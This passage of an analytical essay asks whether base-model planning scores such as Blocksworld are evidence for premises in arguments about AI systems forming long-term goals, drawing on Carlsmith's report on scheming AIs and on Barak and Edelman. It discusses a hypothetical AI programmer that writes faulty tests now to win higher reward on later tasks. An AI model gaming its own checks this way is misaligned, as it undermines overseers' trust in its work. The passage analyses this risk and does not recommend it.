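The second premise still has practical support that base-model scores don't affect, though, because long episodes take too much time to run repeatedly. Carlsmith points out in the report *Scheming AIs* that a developer can't run many year-long attempts at maximising a company's profit. Rohin Shah, who heads alignment and safety for advanced AI at Google DeepMind, said in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that he expected episodes to last a week or a month at most.

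Tests of base models also provide little evidence about the third premise, because testing it requires comparing a model before and after training. Carlsmith describes a way around this premise, in which a developer rewards a model today according to whether an evaluator thinks its actions will increase profit next year. The episode is short, but the feedback concerns the long term. The model might learn to plan for next year's profit or just learn what impresses the evaluator.

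The argument about goals is mostly separate from the one about planning ability. Barak and Edelman imagine an AI programmer that also writes the tests for its future work. It could write a faulty test now, accept a low reward, and earn high rewards on later tasks. They think it wouldn't, because training rewarded each task separately. We can't tell from a perfect Blocksworld score whether they are right, since a model may be able to make a long plan without having any long-term goal of its own. In the same 80,000 Hours interview, Shah expected short training to produce models that seek short-term reward, but said that no argument rules out generalisation to longer tasks.

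Planning skill and goals may be indirectly linked. Carlsmith suspects that training on longer episodes makes long-term goals somewhat more likely, partly because the model gets used to reasoning about distant consequences. A base model could pick up some of that habit from text. This is speculative, and a planning score would be weak evidence for it.

Base-model scores also don't test another of Barak and Edelman's claims, that extra intelligence helps less with long-term strategy because the world is too unpredictable. They cite Swedish data in which the chief executives of large companies scored lower than doctors on army tests but earned about three times as much. Blocksworld is fully predictable, so success there can't show how much skill helps when events are unpredictable.

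A low base score doesn't establish the fourth premise, even if poor elicitation didn't cause it. A larger model might have learned more from the same text. The skill may also be present but too rare to show up, like switching tools in the 1-in-232 models. If the model has learned only the separate steps, post-training may still teach it to combine them, especially when the feedback is more detailed than one reward at the end.

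The conclusion is already false for plans measured in steps. Corrêa and colleagues found that the best post-trained models can write valid plans of several hundred actions, so at least one premise must be false for such plans, whatever the base versions of those models would have scored. The second premise may be the false one, since a model that writes tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning before an answer may have trained on long episodes.
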